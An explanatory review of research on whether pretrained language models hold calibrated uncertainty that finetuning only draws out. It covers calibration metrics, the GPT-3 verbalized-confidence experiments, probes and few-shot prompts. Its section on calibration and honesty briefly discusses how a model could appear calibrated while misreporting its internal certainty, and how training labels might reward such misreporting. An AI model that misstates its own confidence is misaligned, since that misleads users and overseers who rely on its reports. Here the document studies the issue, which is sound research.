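# Do pretrained language models already contain calibrated uncertainty that finetuning only elicits?

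## What would it mean for a pretrained model to contain calibrated uncertainty?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text before it. It answers questions by repeating this prediction, and its wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Many models are poorly calibrated when a user asks how sure they are, but finetuning on a few thousand graded examples, or putting a few dozen in the prompt, can improve their calibration considerably.

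In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to state its confidence on arithmetic problems. They proposed that the model already had features relevant to its own uncertainty, and that training taught it to express them. Other researchers think that such training adds something new, such as a record of which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on whether language models can monitor their own performance, found no consensus on how to define this ability and no clear understanding of how later training affects it.

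### Base models, finetuning and probes

A base model, or pretrained model, is a network that developers have trained on a very large body of text. This training adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that fix what it computes) so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. Finetuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, uses examples meant to make a model express and calibrate confidence in its own answers. Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant, including imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a high score. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) lists several kinds of post-training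 among the factors that researchers suspect of altering calibration, for reasons that nobody yet understands well.

How much an experiment can show about pretraining depends on the kind of model it starts from. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for reliability signals in three models that had already been through instruction tuning, which is finetuning on requests paired with good responses. Signals in such models might come from pretraining or from instruction tuning, so the finding is only indirect evidence about base models. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, studied three base models as well as the assistants developers had made from them.

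A few-shot prompt puts worked examples before the question, without changing the model's weights. Lin and colleagues wrote one for GPT-3 that contained five arithmetic problems, each with an answer and a confidence such as 19% or 67%, and then a sixth problem with the confidence left blank.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Training the probe doesn't change the model. Ashuach and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token of each question, at every fifth layer, and fitted a logistic regression to predict from them whether the model's answer would be right.

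LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, changes the network's internal computation while training relatively few parameters. *LoRA* (2021) describes a method that freezes the original weights and trains only some small added matrices, whose product corrects the frozen ones. For a square weight matrix with 4,096 rows, full finetuning would adjust about 16.8 million numbers, while a LoRA correction of rank 8, the setting Kapoor and colleagues used, would adjust 65,536. Because these corrections change the activations, LoRA can create features that the base model lacked, whereas a probe can only use existing ones.

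### Calibration, discrimination and the scores that measure them

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave the formal definition that Lin and colleagues later adopted. Let $\hat{Y}$ be the prediction, $Y$ the truth and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Calibration is perfect if

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p)=p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

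Of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, then, one expects 80 to be right. A test set rarely holds enough answers at any exact value of $p$ to check this. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare, within each bin, the average confidence with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

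Here $n$ is the number of answers and $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$. Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width. Lin and colleagues put the same number of answers into every bin and called their version MAD (mean absolute deviation). Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) also put the same number of answers into every bin in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The two conventions can give different figures for the same model, so calibration errors from different papers are only roughly comparable.

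The Brier score needs no bins. If $p_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, then

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-c_i)^2$$

and lower is better. A forecaster who says 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens. A perfectly calibrated forecaster can also score well above zero, because the Brier score rewards confidence that moves away from the average in the right direction as well as confidence that is honest on average.

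Discrimination is the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, whatever the scale. Its usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, explain it as the probability that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. With ties counting half,

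$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr(p_{\text{right}}>p_{\text{wrong}})+\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p_{\text{right}}=p_{\text{wrong}}).$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so squeezing them all between 98% and 99% in the same order would not change it.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, and three forecasters put a probability on each answer. Forecaster A says 60% every time. B says 90% for 50 of the answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% for the other 50, of which 15 are right. C sorts the answers into the same two groups as B but says 99% for the first and 80% for the second.

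| Forecaster | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% throughout | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| B | 90% or 30% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| C | 99% or 80% | 0.295 | 0.28 | 0.81 |

The AUROC of B and C comes from counting the 60 × 40 = 2,400 possible pairs of a right answer and a wrong one. In 45 × 35 = 1,575 of them, the right answer is in the upper group and the wrong one is in the lower. Another 750 pairs fall within a single group and count half, so the AUROC is 1,950 / 2,400, or 0.81. C's calibration error is half of the 9-point gap in the upper group plus half of the 50-point gap in the lower one.

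A can be perfectly calibrated using only the model's overall success rate, without information about any single question. On a harder set where the model gets 30% right, A's calibration error rises from 0 to 0.30. A fall in calibration error after finetuning is therefore weak evidence that the model had any self-knowledge to express, at least when the test questions resemble the training questions.

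C has all of B's information, even though C has a worse calibration error and a worse Brier score than A. Anyone who graded those 100 answers would find that C's "99%" answers are right about 90% of the time and C's "80%" answers about 30% of the time, with standard errors of roughly four and six percentage points, and could relabel the two figures to match. Relabelling would not help A, who gave every answer the same number.

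Standard formulas exist for this kind of relabelling. Temperature scaling divides a network's raw scores by a single number before converting them into probabilities. This softens extreme confidences, but on a right-or-wrong judgement it can never bring 80% below 50%, so it would not repair C. Platt scaling also fits a shift. It replaces a confidence whose log-odds are $z$ with $\sigma(az+b)$, where the logistic function $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into a probability. With $a=0.95$ and $b=-2.16$, it turns C's figures into B's.

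The dispute about finetuning depends largely on whether base models resemble A or C. A thousand graded examples are plenty for a model like C, because they only have to correct the scale, but for a model like A they would also have to supply the ranking. Even a good AUROC doesn't settle the dispute, because it doesn't show where the ranking came from. If C's upper group consisted of short sums and its lower group of long multiplications, a forecaster who only counted digits would also reach 0.81.

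### Four senses of "contain"

One place a pretrained model might contain calibrated uncertainty is in its answer probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, the next token is the letter of the answer, so the probability of "B" is the model's confidence in option B. Nakkiran and colleagues cite strong evidence that base models are usually calibrated at the level of the next token. On open questions, the probability of a string no longer equals confidence in the claim, because one claim can be worded in many ways. If a model gives probability 0.4 to "Paris", 0.3 to "It's Paris" and 0.2 to "The capital of France is Paris", its most likely string has a probability of only 0.4, although the three answers naming Paris total 0.9. Kapoor and colleagues point out that length also distorts the measure, because every extra token lowers the probability of the string, even when it adds nothing to the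 claim.

The spread of sampled answers gets round the problem of wording. Nakkiran and colleagues draw many answers to the same question at temperature 1, that is, from the model's own unaltered distribution, and have a second model reduce each one to a short canonical form. Semantic confidence is the share of the most common meaning. In symbols, if $B(z)$ is the meaning of the string $z$, and $p(z \mid x)$ its probability given the question $x$, then

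$$\text{semantic confidence}(x)=\max_k \sum_{z:\,B(z)=k} p(z \mid x).$$

Confidence measured by agreement between samples depends heavily on the sampling temperature. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so all the samples agree and the measured confidence is 100% on every question. Even at temperature 1, an observer has to calculate this confidence from many runs, which does not by itself show that any single run contains a summary of it.

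Agreement between samples also differs from correctness, because a false belief held as firmly as a true one produces the same spread of answers. *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudever, 2026) measures agreement by output consistency, $1-H/\log M$, where $H$ is the entropy of the model's distribution over $M$ answer options. If a model puts 97% on a wrong answer to a four-option question and 1% on each of the other options, its chance of answering correctly is 0.01, but its output consistency is 0.88.

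The activations may also contain information that a probe can read but that doesn't appear in the output. A probe is trained on graded answers, so it can use anything in the activations that correlates with correctness. Ashuach and colleagues divide the contents of the activations into a public part, such as the subject of the question, which any model would register, and a private part specific to the model, such as whether it has retrieved the fact from memory. Either part can make a probe accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't show that the probe is reading the private part. Kadavath and colleagues trained a related estimate, P(IK), for "I know", which uses the question alone to predict the probability that the model will answer correctly. But they finetuned the whole network along with the added output, so P(IK) doesn't directly measure what the frozen model contained.

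In the most demanding sense of "contain", the model uses the internal signal when it states its confidence or chooses whether to answer or pass. It may state its confidence as a number or word, which is called verbalized confidence. Confidence can also be measured as P(True), the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer to a question is true or false. Either measure could correlate with the signal without being caused by it, since the measure and the signal could have a common cause. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* therefore adds a causal test, which alters the activations along the relevant directions and checks whether the stated confidence changes.

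In practice, a model can do better in one of these senses than in another. Steyvers and Peters report that confidence measures based on token probabilities tend to separate right answers from wrong ones better than verbalized confidence does. They interpret this gap as a difference between what models internally "know" and what they express. Finetuning might close this gap without adding any knowledge.

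### The elicitation hypothesis and its rivals

According to the elicitation hypothesis, the base model already contains information about how reliable its answers are, and finetuning only teaches the model to express that information. The information may be in the answer probabilities, the spread of samples or the activations. The hypothesis can be true even if the base model gives poor estimates when asked to state its confidence as a percentage.

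*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* sets out a cautious version, in which the pretrained model has a weak ability to evaluate itself and later training connects this internal signal to its reports and decisions. On this view, the model's stated confidence should track its uncertainty to some degree even before it is trained to report it. Training in one format should also carry over to another, so a model that has learned only when to hand a question over to someone else should become better at stating percentages. The comparison with forecaster C also implies that a small number of examples should be enough, and that the improvement should extend to subjects the examples did not cover.

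If the pre-existing signal is the model's own uncertainty over its answers, finetuning that only exposes it will leave the model overconfident wherever it assigns high probability to a wrong answer. Yax and colleagues call confidence based on this signal first-person metacognition, because it reflects the model's own state.

One rival account is that finetuning teaches surface cues of difficulty. Kapoor and colleagues illustrate it with a friend, Alice, who dabbles in many languages. Someone who speaks only English but has recorded Alice's error rate in each language can guess how likely she is to go wrong by recognising the language from its sound. A finetuned model might similarly learn that it usually gets long multiplications, or questions on medieval law, wrong. This knowledge would be specific to that model but new to it, since it came from the graded examples. Yax and colleagues call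 this third-person metacognition, the kind that an outside observer could acquire.

If this account is right, confidence should match accuracy on topics close to the training data but not on topics further away. A simple classifier that sees only features such as the number of digits and the arithmetic operation should do about as well as the finetuned model. As another check, Kapoor and colleagues replace the model's answers in the training data with incorrect ones but keep the labels that record whether its original answers were right. This swap greatly worsens the predictions of a learner that judges whether the answer fits the question, but does not affect a learner that relies on the topic of the question.

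A second objection is that the model may have learned how hard questions are in general, rather than whether it knows the answers itself. Kadavath and colleagues conceded this possibility for a model trained on its own record of right and wrong answers. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) argues similarly that predicting correctness is a skill one model can learn from the past results of many, with little or no help from introspection. If so, a second model trained on the first one's record should forecast the first one's errors as well as the first model can.

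Two things complicate that comparison. A stronger model has learned more of the correct answers, so it better predicts whether any model's answer is correct, which is why Xiao and colleagues also ran the test without showing the answer. Models also tend to get the same questions wrong, so a signal internal to one model will also predict another model's errors. Ashuach and colleagues address this by comparing probes only on questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the probes detect only general difficulty, a model's own activations should give no advantage on those questions.

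The general-difficulty account is compatible with much of the elicitation hypothesis's claim about when the signal arises. A base model may well have learned from its training text which questions people find hard, and finetuning would then elicit this existing information, but the information would not be about the model itself. Few-shot learning and wide transfer are therefore evidence that some useful signal existed before finetuning, but comparisons between models are needed to show that the signal concerns this model in particular.

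The last alternative explanation is that finetuning changes the internal features themselves, so that the trained model computes an estimate of its reliability that the base model did not. Kapoor and colleagues compared a probe trained on frozen activations with a version, trained on the same graded answers, in which LoRA could also modify the network. The probe should perform nearly as well as the LoRA version if the base model already has the features, and worse if training has to create them. But the probe might also perform worse because the base model holds the information in a form too complex for a small classifier to extract, in which case LoRA would be making the information easier to extract rather than creating it.

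*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* predicts, among other things, that uncertainty should become easier to read from the activations with a linear probe as training proceeds. This prediction has a similar ambiguity, because it would hold whether finetuning connected an existing signal to the output or built a new one. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how much a probe could read before finetuning and whether the trained model's confidence depends on those same features.

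## What did the GPT-3 experiment that raised the question find?

The elicitation hypothesis began as an explanation for a result in arithmetic. Lin and colleagues wanted GPT-3 to write out its confidence, so that a user would not need access to its answer probabilities. The writer Gwern Branwen had already shown in 2020 that GPT-3 could do this for simple trivia questions when the prompt contained similar questions. Lin and colleagues tested whether the skill carried over to questions unlike the training examples. It partly did, both after finetuning and with only 50 examples in the prompt, and they took this as tentative evidence for the hypothesis.

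### The arithmetic tasks and the training labels

The experiment used davinci, the GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters. Smaller models got so many of the problems wrong that a forecaster could say 0% every time and still be reasonably well calibrated.

Lin and colleagues built CalibratedMath, a test suite in which a program generates questions for 21 arithmetic tasks. Seven of the tasks, including addition, subtraction and rounding, form the Add-subtract set, which supplied the training examples. Eight form the Multiply-divide set, which includes multiplication, remainders and percentages. The other six form the Multi-answer set, where a question such as "Name any prime number below 208" has many right answers. Each task has sub-tasks that differ in the number of digits and the number format (1000 or 1,000), and Add-subtract has 109 sub-tasks.

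Arithmetic suited the experiment because GPT-3's errors differ from people's, so the model could not find the right confidence by imitating how sure a human writer would sound. It outperformed most people on a computer security quiz but did much worse on products as simple as 2 × 3 × 7.

To make the training labels, Lin and colleagues had GPT-3 answer 100 questions from each Add-subtract sub-task. The prompt contained no examples, and GPT-3 always chose its most likely token (greedy decoding). The share of right answers in the sub-task became the label for all 100 answers. If GPT-3 got 61 of 100 subtractions of a certain size right, all 100 answers got the label "61%", including the 39 wrong ones. This gave about 10,000 examples. The answers then stayed fixed, and finetuning concerned only the confidence that followed them.

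These labels don't show which individual answers were right. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low confidence because GPT-3 fails at most two-digit multiplications. A model could fit the labels perfectly by recognising the sub-task and recalling its success rate, using what Yax and colleagues call third-person metacognition. Lin and colleagues thought reinforcement learning, with rewards based on how each answer turned out, was more principled, but OpenAI's interface made it easier to train the model to imitate fixed labels.

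The researchers stopped training after about 2,700 examples. After that, the fit to the labels kept improving, but the Brier score on individual training answers levelled off or got worse. They point out that a model giving 100% to a right answer and 0% to a wrong one would have a perfect Brier score, yet training would still penalise it for missing a label of 50%. The worsening might mean that GPT-3 had some information about individual answers, which further training suppressed. This is only weak evidence, though, because finetuning rewarded GPT-3 for reproducing the exact text of the label, and matching the text more closely does not necessarily bring the number closer to the truth.

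### How far the confidence transferred

The two test sets, Multi-answer and Multiply-divide, differ in content from the training set, Add-subtract. Multi-answer is also much easier for GPT-3, whose median accuracy is 65% there and 21% on Add-subtract, so a well-calibrated model has to state higher confidence on Multi-answer than it was usually trained to state. Multiply-divide is slightly harder than Add-subtract.

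Lin and colleagues compared the finetuned model's written percentages with GPT-3's answer probability before any finetuning, and with P(True) after finetuning on whether each individual answer was right. They also included a constant equal to the average accuracy on the training set, the single figure that scored best there. They multiply both scores by 100. The last row of the table follows from their figures but is not in their paper.

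| Source of confidence | Multi-answer: Brier score | Multi-answer: calibration error | Multiply-divide: Brier score | Multiply-divide: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized numbers, finetuned | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Answer probability, no finetuning | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| P(True), finetuned | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
| Constant from the training set | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
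| Constant at the test set's true accuracy | 24.4 | 0 | 14.6 | 0 |

If a model gets a share $a$ of a test set right, a constant confidence $c$ has a calibration error of $|a-c|$ and a Brier score of

$$a(1-a)+(a-c)^2.$$

The constant baseline's published scores imply average accuracies of about 26% on Add-subtract, 58% on Multi-answer and 18% on Multiply-divide. Giving every question in a test set the same probability, equal to the set's true accuracy, would therefore produce a Brier score of 24.4 on Multi-answer and 14.6 on Multiply-divide.

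The finetuned percentages score better than that on Multi-answer, at 22.0, so they must separate right answers from wrong ones to some extent. GPT-3 also became more confident on this easier set. The gap between average confidence and average accuracy cannot exceed the calibration error, 16.4 points, so average confidence on Multi-answer was at least 41%, compared with about 26% in the training labels. The labels did not indicate that these unfamiliar questions were easier. This is the best evidence in the experiment that finetuning did more than teach GPT-3 a list of success rates, although the model remained underconfident.

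The result on Multiply-divide looks much worse. The constant has a slightly lower Brier score than the finetuned percentages and less than half their calibration error. Even so, the percentages contain information about which answers are right. Suppose someone who knew the test results shifted the confidences in each of the $K$ bins until their average matched the accuracy of that bin. The Brier score, on its original scale from 0 to 1, would become

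$$\text{Brier}-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\text{acc}_k-\text{conf}_k)^2\;\le\;\text{Brier}-\text{MAD}^2,$$

because the average of the squared gaps is at least the square of the average gap. For the finetuned percentages on Multiply-divide, the correction is at least 0.19², or 3.6 points on the paper's scale, which leaves a Brier score of 11.9 or less. That is well below the 14.6 of a forecaster with no information about individual questions. The model resembles forecaster C, whose ranking was good and whose scale was wrong.

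The same correction changes the comparison between the two finetuned methods. On Multi-answer, P(True)'s score falls from 33.7 to 19.0 or less, so its poor score there comes from underconfidence, not from failing to tell right answers from wrong ones. The advantage of written percentages on that set may come entirely from how the probabilities are scaled.

Lin and colleagues also reversed the training, finetuning GPT-3 on Multiply-divide and testing it on the other two sets. On Add-subtract, the written percentages scored 17.0, better than the constant's 20.1 but worse than the 15.5 of the answer probability without finetuning. On Multi-answer they scored 36.3, compared with 22.0 after training on Add-subtract, and their calibration error of 40.7 was slightly worse than the constant's 39.5. Lin and colleagues attribute part of the poor Multi-answer result to the labels, since confidences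 above 50% hardly occur in the Multiply-divide training data but most Multi-answer tasks require them. Correcting the bins would lower the Multi-answer score from 36.3 to below 20. The ranking of answers therefore held up when the training set changed, but the scale of the percentages depended on which labels GPT-3 had seen.

### Did GPT-3 learn to write out its answer probability?

A model could produce these results by converting its answer probability into a written percentage. Lin and colleagues reject this explanation because the written percentages do much better than the answer probability on Multi-answer, and because the two methods' Brier scores are only moderately correlated across sub-tasks on Multiply-divide.

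The comparison on Multi-answer is weaker evidence than it seems, because answer probability is a bad measure of confidence on questions with many right answers, whatever the model knows. "Name any number smaller than 621" has hundreds of right answers, so a model that is certain to answer correctly may still give each one a low probability. The correlation is also inconclusive. It is between the methods' errors, not their confidences, and a distorted copy of the answer probability would also have different errors from the original. Lin and colleagues have shown that GPT-3 did not copy its answer probability unchanged, but it may still have used an altered form of it.

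On Multiply-divide, where each question has one right answer, the answer probability without finetuning has a Brier score of 10.4, better than any of the finetuned methods. GPT-3 therefore already contained useful information about its reliability on these questions before finetuning. This supports the elicitation hypothesis about the base model but counts against its account of finetuning, because the confidence the finetuned model stated was a worse estimate than its own output probabilities.

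### Did it learn surface cues?

GPT-3 might also have learned simple rules, such as giving lower confidence for longer numbers. To test this, Lin and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the same training labels, using only the number of digits, the operation and the number format, which they knew predicted difficulty for GPT-3. They reported its results alongside those of a linear probe, discussed below, and a version of the finetuned model that expressed confidence with one of five words instead of a percentage.

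| Source of confidence | Multi-answer: Brier score | Multi-answer: calibration error | Multiply-divide: Brier score | Multiply-divide: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized words, finetuned | 29.0 | 24.0 | 12.7 | 10.6 |
| Logistic regression on surface features | 29.7 | 31.2 | 17.7 | 18.5 |
| Linear probe on embeddings | 31.2 | 30.1 | 14.0 | 14.2 |

The finetuned model beats the regression on both sets, but by only 0.7 points in Brier score on Multi-answer. Lin and colleagues describe words and numbers as performing similarly, yet on Multi-answer the written percentages score 22.0 and the words 29.0. If the table used the percentages instead, GPT-3's lead over the regression would grow to 7.7 points on Multi-answer and shrink from 5.0 to 2.2 on Multiply-divide, where the regression would have a slightly lower calibration error. The claim that GPT-3 outperforms these heuristics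 holds for the Brier score of either version.

The regression also had a disadvantage that GPT-3 did not. It was trained on addition, subtraction and similar operations, then tested on multiplication and prime numbers. If it treated each operation as a separate category, it had no training examples showing how hard the new ones were. GPT-3 could have learned from its pretraining text that long division is harder than naming a number below 100, and that kind of general knowledge about difficulty would transfer better than a digit count. In their slides for a talk on the work, Lin and colleagues make a suitably narrow claim, ruling out only the heuristics they tested.

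### What the probe could read

Lin and colleagues then used a linear probe to look for the information inside the model. They had no direct access to davinci's activations, so they used embeddings from OpenAI's interface. Each embedding was a list of numbers representing a question together with GPT-3's answer. The probe's task was to predict from the embedding whether the answer was right.

On Multiply-divide, the probe's Brier score of 14.0 is clearly better than the regression's 17.7 and slightly better than the 14.6 of a forecaster who knows only the true accuracy. Correcting the probe's bins would lower its score to 12.0 or less, so the probe did find information that separates right answers from wrong ones. On Multi-answer, the probe's score of 31.2 is worse than the regression's 29.7, and Lin and colleagues claim generalization for the probe only on Multiply-divide.

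They also projected the Multiply-divide embeddings onto a plane and coloured each point by whether the answer was right. After five passes of training, a straight line separated the two colours reasonably well. But the projection was itself trained, and the separation emerged as training progressed. An embedding that recorded only the operation and the size of the numbers could produce a similar picture, because easy sub-tasks would fall on one side and hard ones on the other.

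The probe's inputs came from a different network. OpenAI's *Introducing text and code embeddings* (2022) describes the embedding models as descendants of GPT-3, tuned for tasks such as text similarity. In *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training*, Neelakantan, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe training GPT models further to give similar embeddings to neighbouring pieces of text from the internet and dissimilar embeddings to pieces from different places. The embedding is the last layer's activation at a marker at the end of the text.

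This extra training used no labels for right and wrong arithmetic, so it probably didn't teach the model when GPT-3's sums were correct. Lin and colleagues expected embeddings from the pretrained model to give similar results, but they did not test this. The extra training could have made some features easier or harder for a linear probe to read. Kapoor and colleagues later avoided this problem by probing base models.

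In their slides, Lin and colleagues are not quite consistent about how much this evidence shows. They answer "Maybe" to the question of whether the finetuned model uses features of the pretrained one, but conclude that the result likely depends on "eliciting latent uncertainty". The more cautious answer fits the probe results better.

### Fifty examples in the prompt

Lin and colleagues also tested GPT-3 with few-shot prompts, which gave evidence that does not depend on the embeddings. For every test question, they put a new random set of labelled Add-subtract examples in the prompt. With few examples, GPT-3 was visibly miscalibrated. It began to improve at 25, and with 50 its calibration curves came close to those of the finetuned model, which had trained on more than 2,500. Lin and colleagues think 50 examples cover so little of CalibratedMath that GPT-3 is unlikely to have learned new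 features from them that would work on both test sets. They find it more plausible that the examples helped it locate a task for which it already had the features.

The experiment's idea of locating a task comes from *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021), which found that GPT-3 could do better on some tasks with no examples than with a few. Reynolds and McDonell reasoned that if examples are sometimes unnecessary, they serve to show the model which of the tasks it has already learned it should do.

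The finetuned and few-shot results are not directly comparable because Lin and colleagues obtained the confidences differently. For the finetuned model, they used greedy decoding and took the percentage that GPT-3 wrote. For the few-shot prompts, they took the five most likely tokens and averaged the corresponding confidences, weighted by probability. If GPT-3 gave equal probability to 50% and 70%, this method would record 60%, a figure that GPT-3 might never write. Averaging the finetuned model's percentages in the same way lowers its Brier score on Multi-answer only from 22.0 to 21.5. But Lin and colleagues report that the choice of decoding matters more when there are few examples, so averaging probably makes the 50-example prompt look better than greedy decoding would. They concede that averaging is less in the spirit of verbalized confidence and present it as a way to gauge what the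 model can do. That is reasonable for studying what a base model contains, but the result does not show that GPT-3 could write good percentages after 50 examples.

The prompt also supplied more information than its 50 examples suggest. Each label summarises GPT-3's results on 100 questions. If the examples were drawn at random without favouring any of the 109 sub-tasks, they would cover about 40 of them, so the labels in a single prompt would draw on roughly 4,000 graded answers. Because the prompt also shows each question's digits and operations, 40 success rates are enough to suggest a rule about which sums GPT-3 gets wrong.

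Later research has shown that few-shot prompts can do more than indicate a familiar task. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) gave models examples from 16 classification datasets and replaced the natural labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols. A model could then succeed only by learning from the examples which symbol stood for which class. With 16 examples, davinci did as well with the arbitrary labels as with the natural ones.

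Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) tested Llama 2 models on private messages between two of the authors, which no pretraining data could have contained, in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*. The models learned from examples in the prompt to tell who had written a message, with accuracy well above chance. De Wynter (2025) argues in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* that learning from a prompt meets the mathematical definition of learning, even though the model relies on its prior knowledge as well as the examples.

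The models in these experiments may still have relied on distinctions they could already make. Davinci could presumably tell a favourable film review from a hostile one before Pan and colleagues asked it to label them 0 and 1, and they accept that models may map new patterns back to concepts from pretraining. Their result therefore weakens the claim that a few examples can only locate a task learned in pretraining, but it is compatible with the weaker claim that 50 examples could not have created the features GPT-3 used. However, the size of a number and the name of an operation are also features that GPT-3 had before finetuning. The few-shot result therefore supports Lin and colleagues' claim that useful features already existed, but not their conclusion that GPT-3 expresses its own uncertainty.

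Lin and colleagues don't report a test with shuffled confidence labels in the prompt, which would have been an informative control. If GPT-3 had stayed just as well calibrated, the examples would have served only to show what kind of output to give. Kossen and colleagues ran this kind of test on ordinary classification tasks and found that random labels nearly always made the predicted probabilities worse when the model could do the task at all. Few-shot results from later base models, with other prompts and subjects, test the argument more broadly.

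### Confidence expressed as "john" or "sam"

For the version with words, Lin and colleagues divided the range from 0 to 100% into five equal bands and assigned a word to each. They first tried words ordered from "lowest" to "highest", then the names "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom", which have no natural order. The names worked very slightly better, and all the word results they report come from models trained on them.

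They do not explain the difference, which may be too small to need an explanation. One plausible reason is that words such as "high" and "medium" already have associations from pretraining that finetuning has to override, while a first name has no established connection with confidence. Research on few-shot prompts has found similar interference. Pan and colleagues noticed that even the label "0" is biased towards negative classes, so they assigned their symbols at random to cancel such biases. Kossen and colleagues found that when the labels on a prompt's examples contradict a preference from pretraining, the examples usually fail to overcome it.

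GPT-3 could not have learned from its pretraining text which band of accuracy "sam" stood for, so it must have learned this from the training examples. This holds whether it sorted the answers by an internal sense of uncertainty or by the number of digits. Even under the elicitation hypothesis, then, the model has to learn a code for reporting what it can already distinguish.

GPT-3 also seems to have learned the percentages partly as arbitrary labels. Lin and colleagues suspect that the finetuned model would write "96%" only if that exact figure had appeared as a label in training, which would explain the jagged shape of its calibration curves. A model that had learned the percentages as quantities could have filled in the missing values. Relying on familiar labels would also help explain why GPT-3 stayed so underconfident on Multi-answer after training on Multiply-divide, where high percentages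 were rare.

### Calibration and honesty

Lin and colleagues were interested in calibration partly as a route to honest models. They call a model honest if it can communicate in natural language everything it represents internally, without misrepresenting any of it. A model that reports its confidence faithfully would meet part of this definition. Honesty differs from truthfulness, which their slides define as avoiding falsehoods. An honest model with a false belief would report the belief, and its developers could then correct it.

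Calibration alone doesn't establish that GPT-3 was reporting an internal state, as Lin and colleagues recognise, because a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person whose beliefs it does not share. They reply that good calibration on diverse questions would make such misrepresentation unlikely. GPT-3's unusual pattern of arithmetic errors does make it implausible that the model was imitating a human. But GPT-3 could still have learned its own success rates from the labels, which would make it calibrated without reporting any internal state.

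The labels could even have trained GPT-3 to be less honest in the paper's sense. Suppose that it internally represented "10 × 10 = 100" as almost certain, but its accuracy on that sub-task was 20%. Finetuning would then reward it for writing "20%", which would match its average accuracy on the sub-task but misreport its internal certainty about that question.

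## How well calibrated is a base model given only a prompt?

Lin and colleagues tested their 50-example prompt on one model, GPT-3, and one subject. Later in 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested prompts on four base models, with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters, and on subjects from trivia to programming. The largest model gave well-calibrated answer probabilities on multiple-choice questions. It could also distinguish its own right answers from its wrong ones to a useful degree, but its estimates of the probability that an answer was right were poorly calibrated until the prompt included examples from the same task.

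### Multiple choice with lettered options

The multiple-choice prompts had this form:

```
Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun?
Choices:
 (A) Venus
 (B) Mercury
 (C) Mars
Answer:
```

On BIG Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, the biggest models assigned well-calibrated probabilities to the answer letters with no examples in the prompt, and calibration was better with five examples. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases. The largest model was also well calibrated on LogiQA, a set of logic problems that were hard for it, and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

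Calibration depended heavily on the question format. Kadavath and colleagues found worse calibration with BIG Bench's default format, which lists the options without letters, so the model has to write out the whole answer. Letters avoid the problem of one answer having many wordings, and seeing the options first shows the model how specific the answer should be. Poor calibration in one format is therefore weak evidence that a base model lacks information about its reliability, since the same model may be much better calibrated in another.

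### The "none of the above" failure

A model can do well on these questions just by comparing the options. To test whether it could judge each option independently, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above". On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, accuracy fell sharply and the calibration of that option became much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose it too rarely, and including five or 20 examples in the prompt did not solve the problem.

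The probabilities of the options have to add up to about 100%. Suppose a model gives 70% to the right option and 20%, 6% and 4% to the others. If "none of the above" replaces the right option, that option should get the 70%. A model that only rescales the other three probabilities would instead give 67% to an option it had given 20%.

Newer base models still have this weakness. In *WiCkeD*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) replaced a random option with "none of the above" in six benchmarks and put five examples in the prompt. Eight base models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families lost 9 to 20 percentage points of accuracy, and their instruction-tuned versions lost 11 to 16. Part of this loss is expected, because rejecting every option is harder than recognising the right one.

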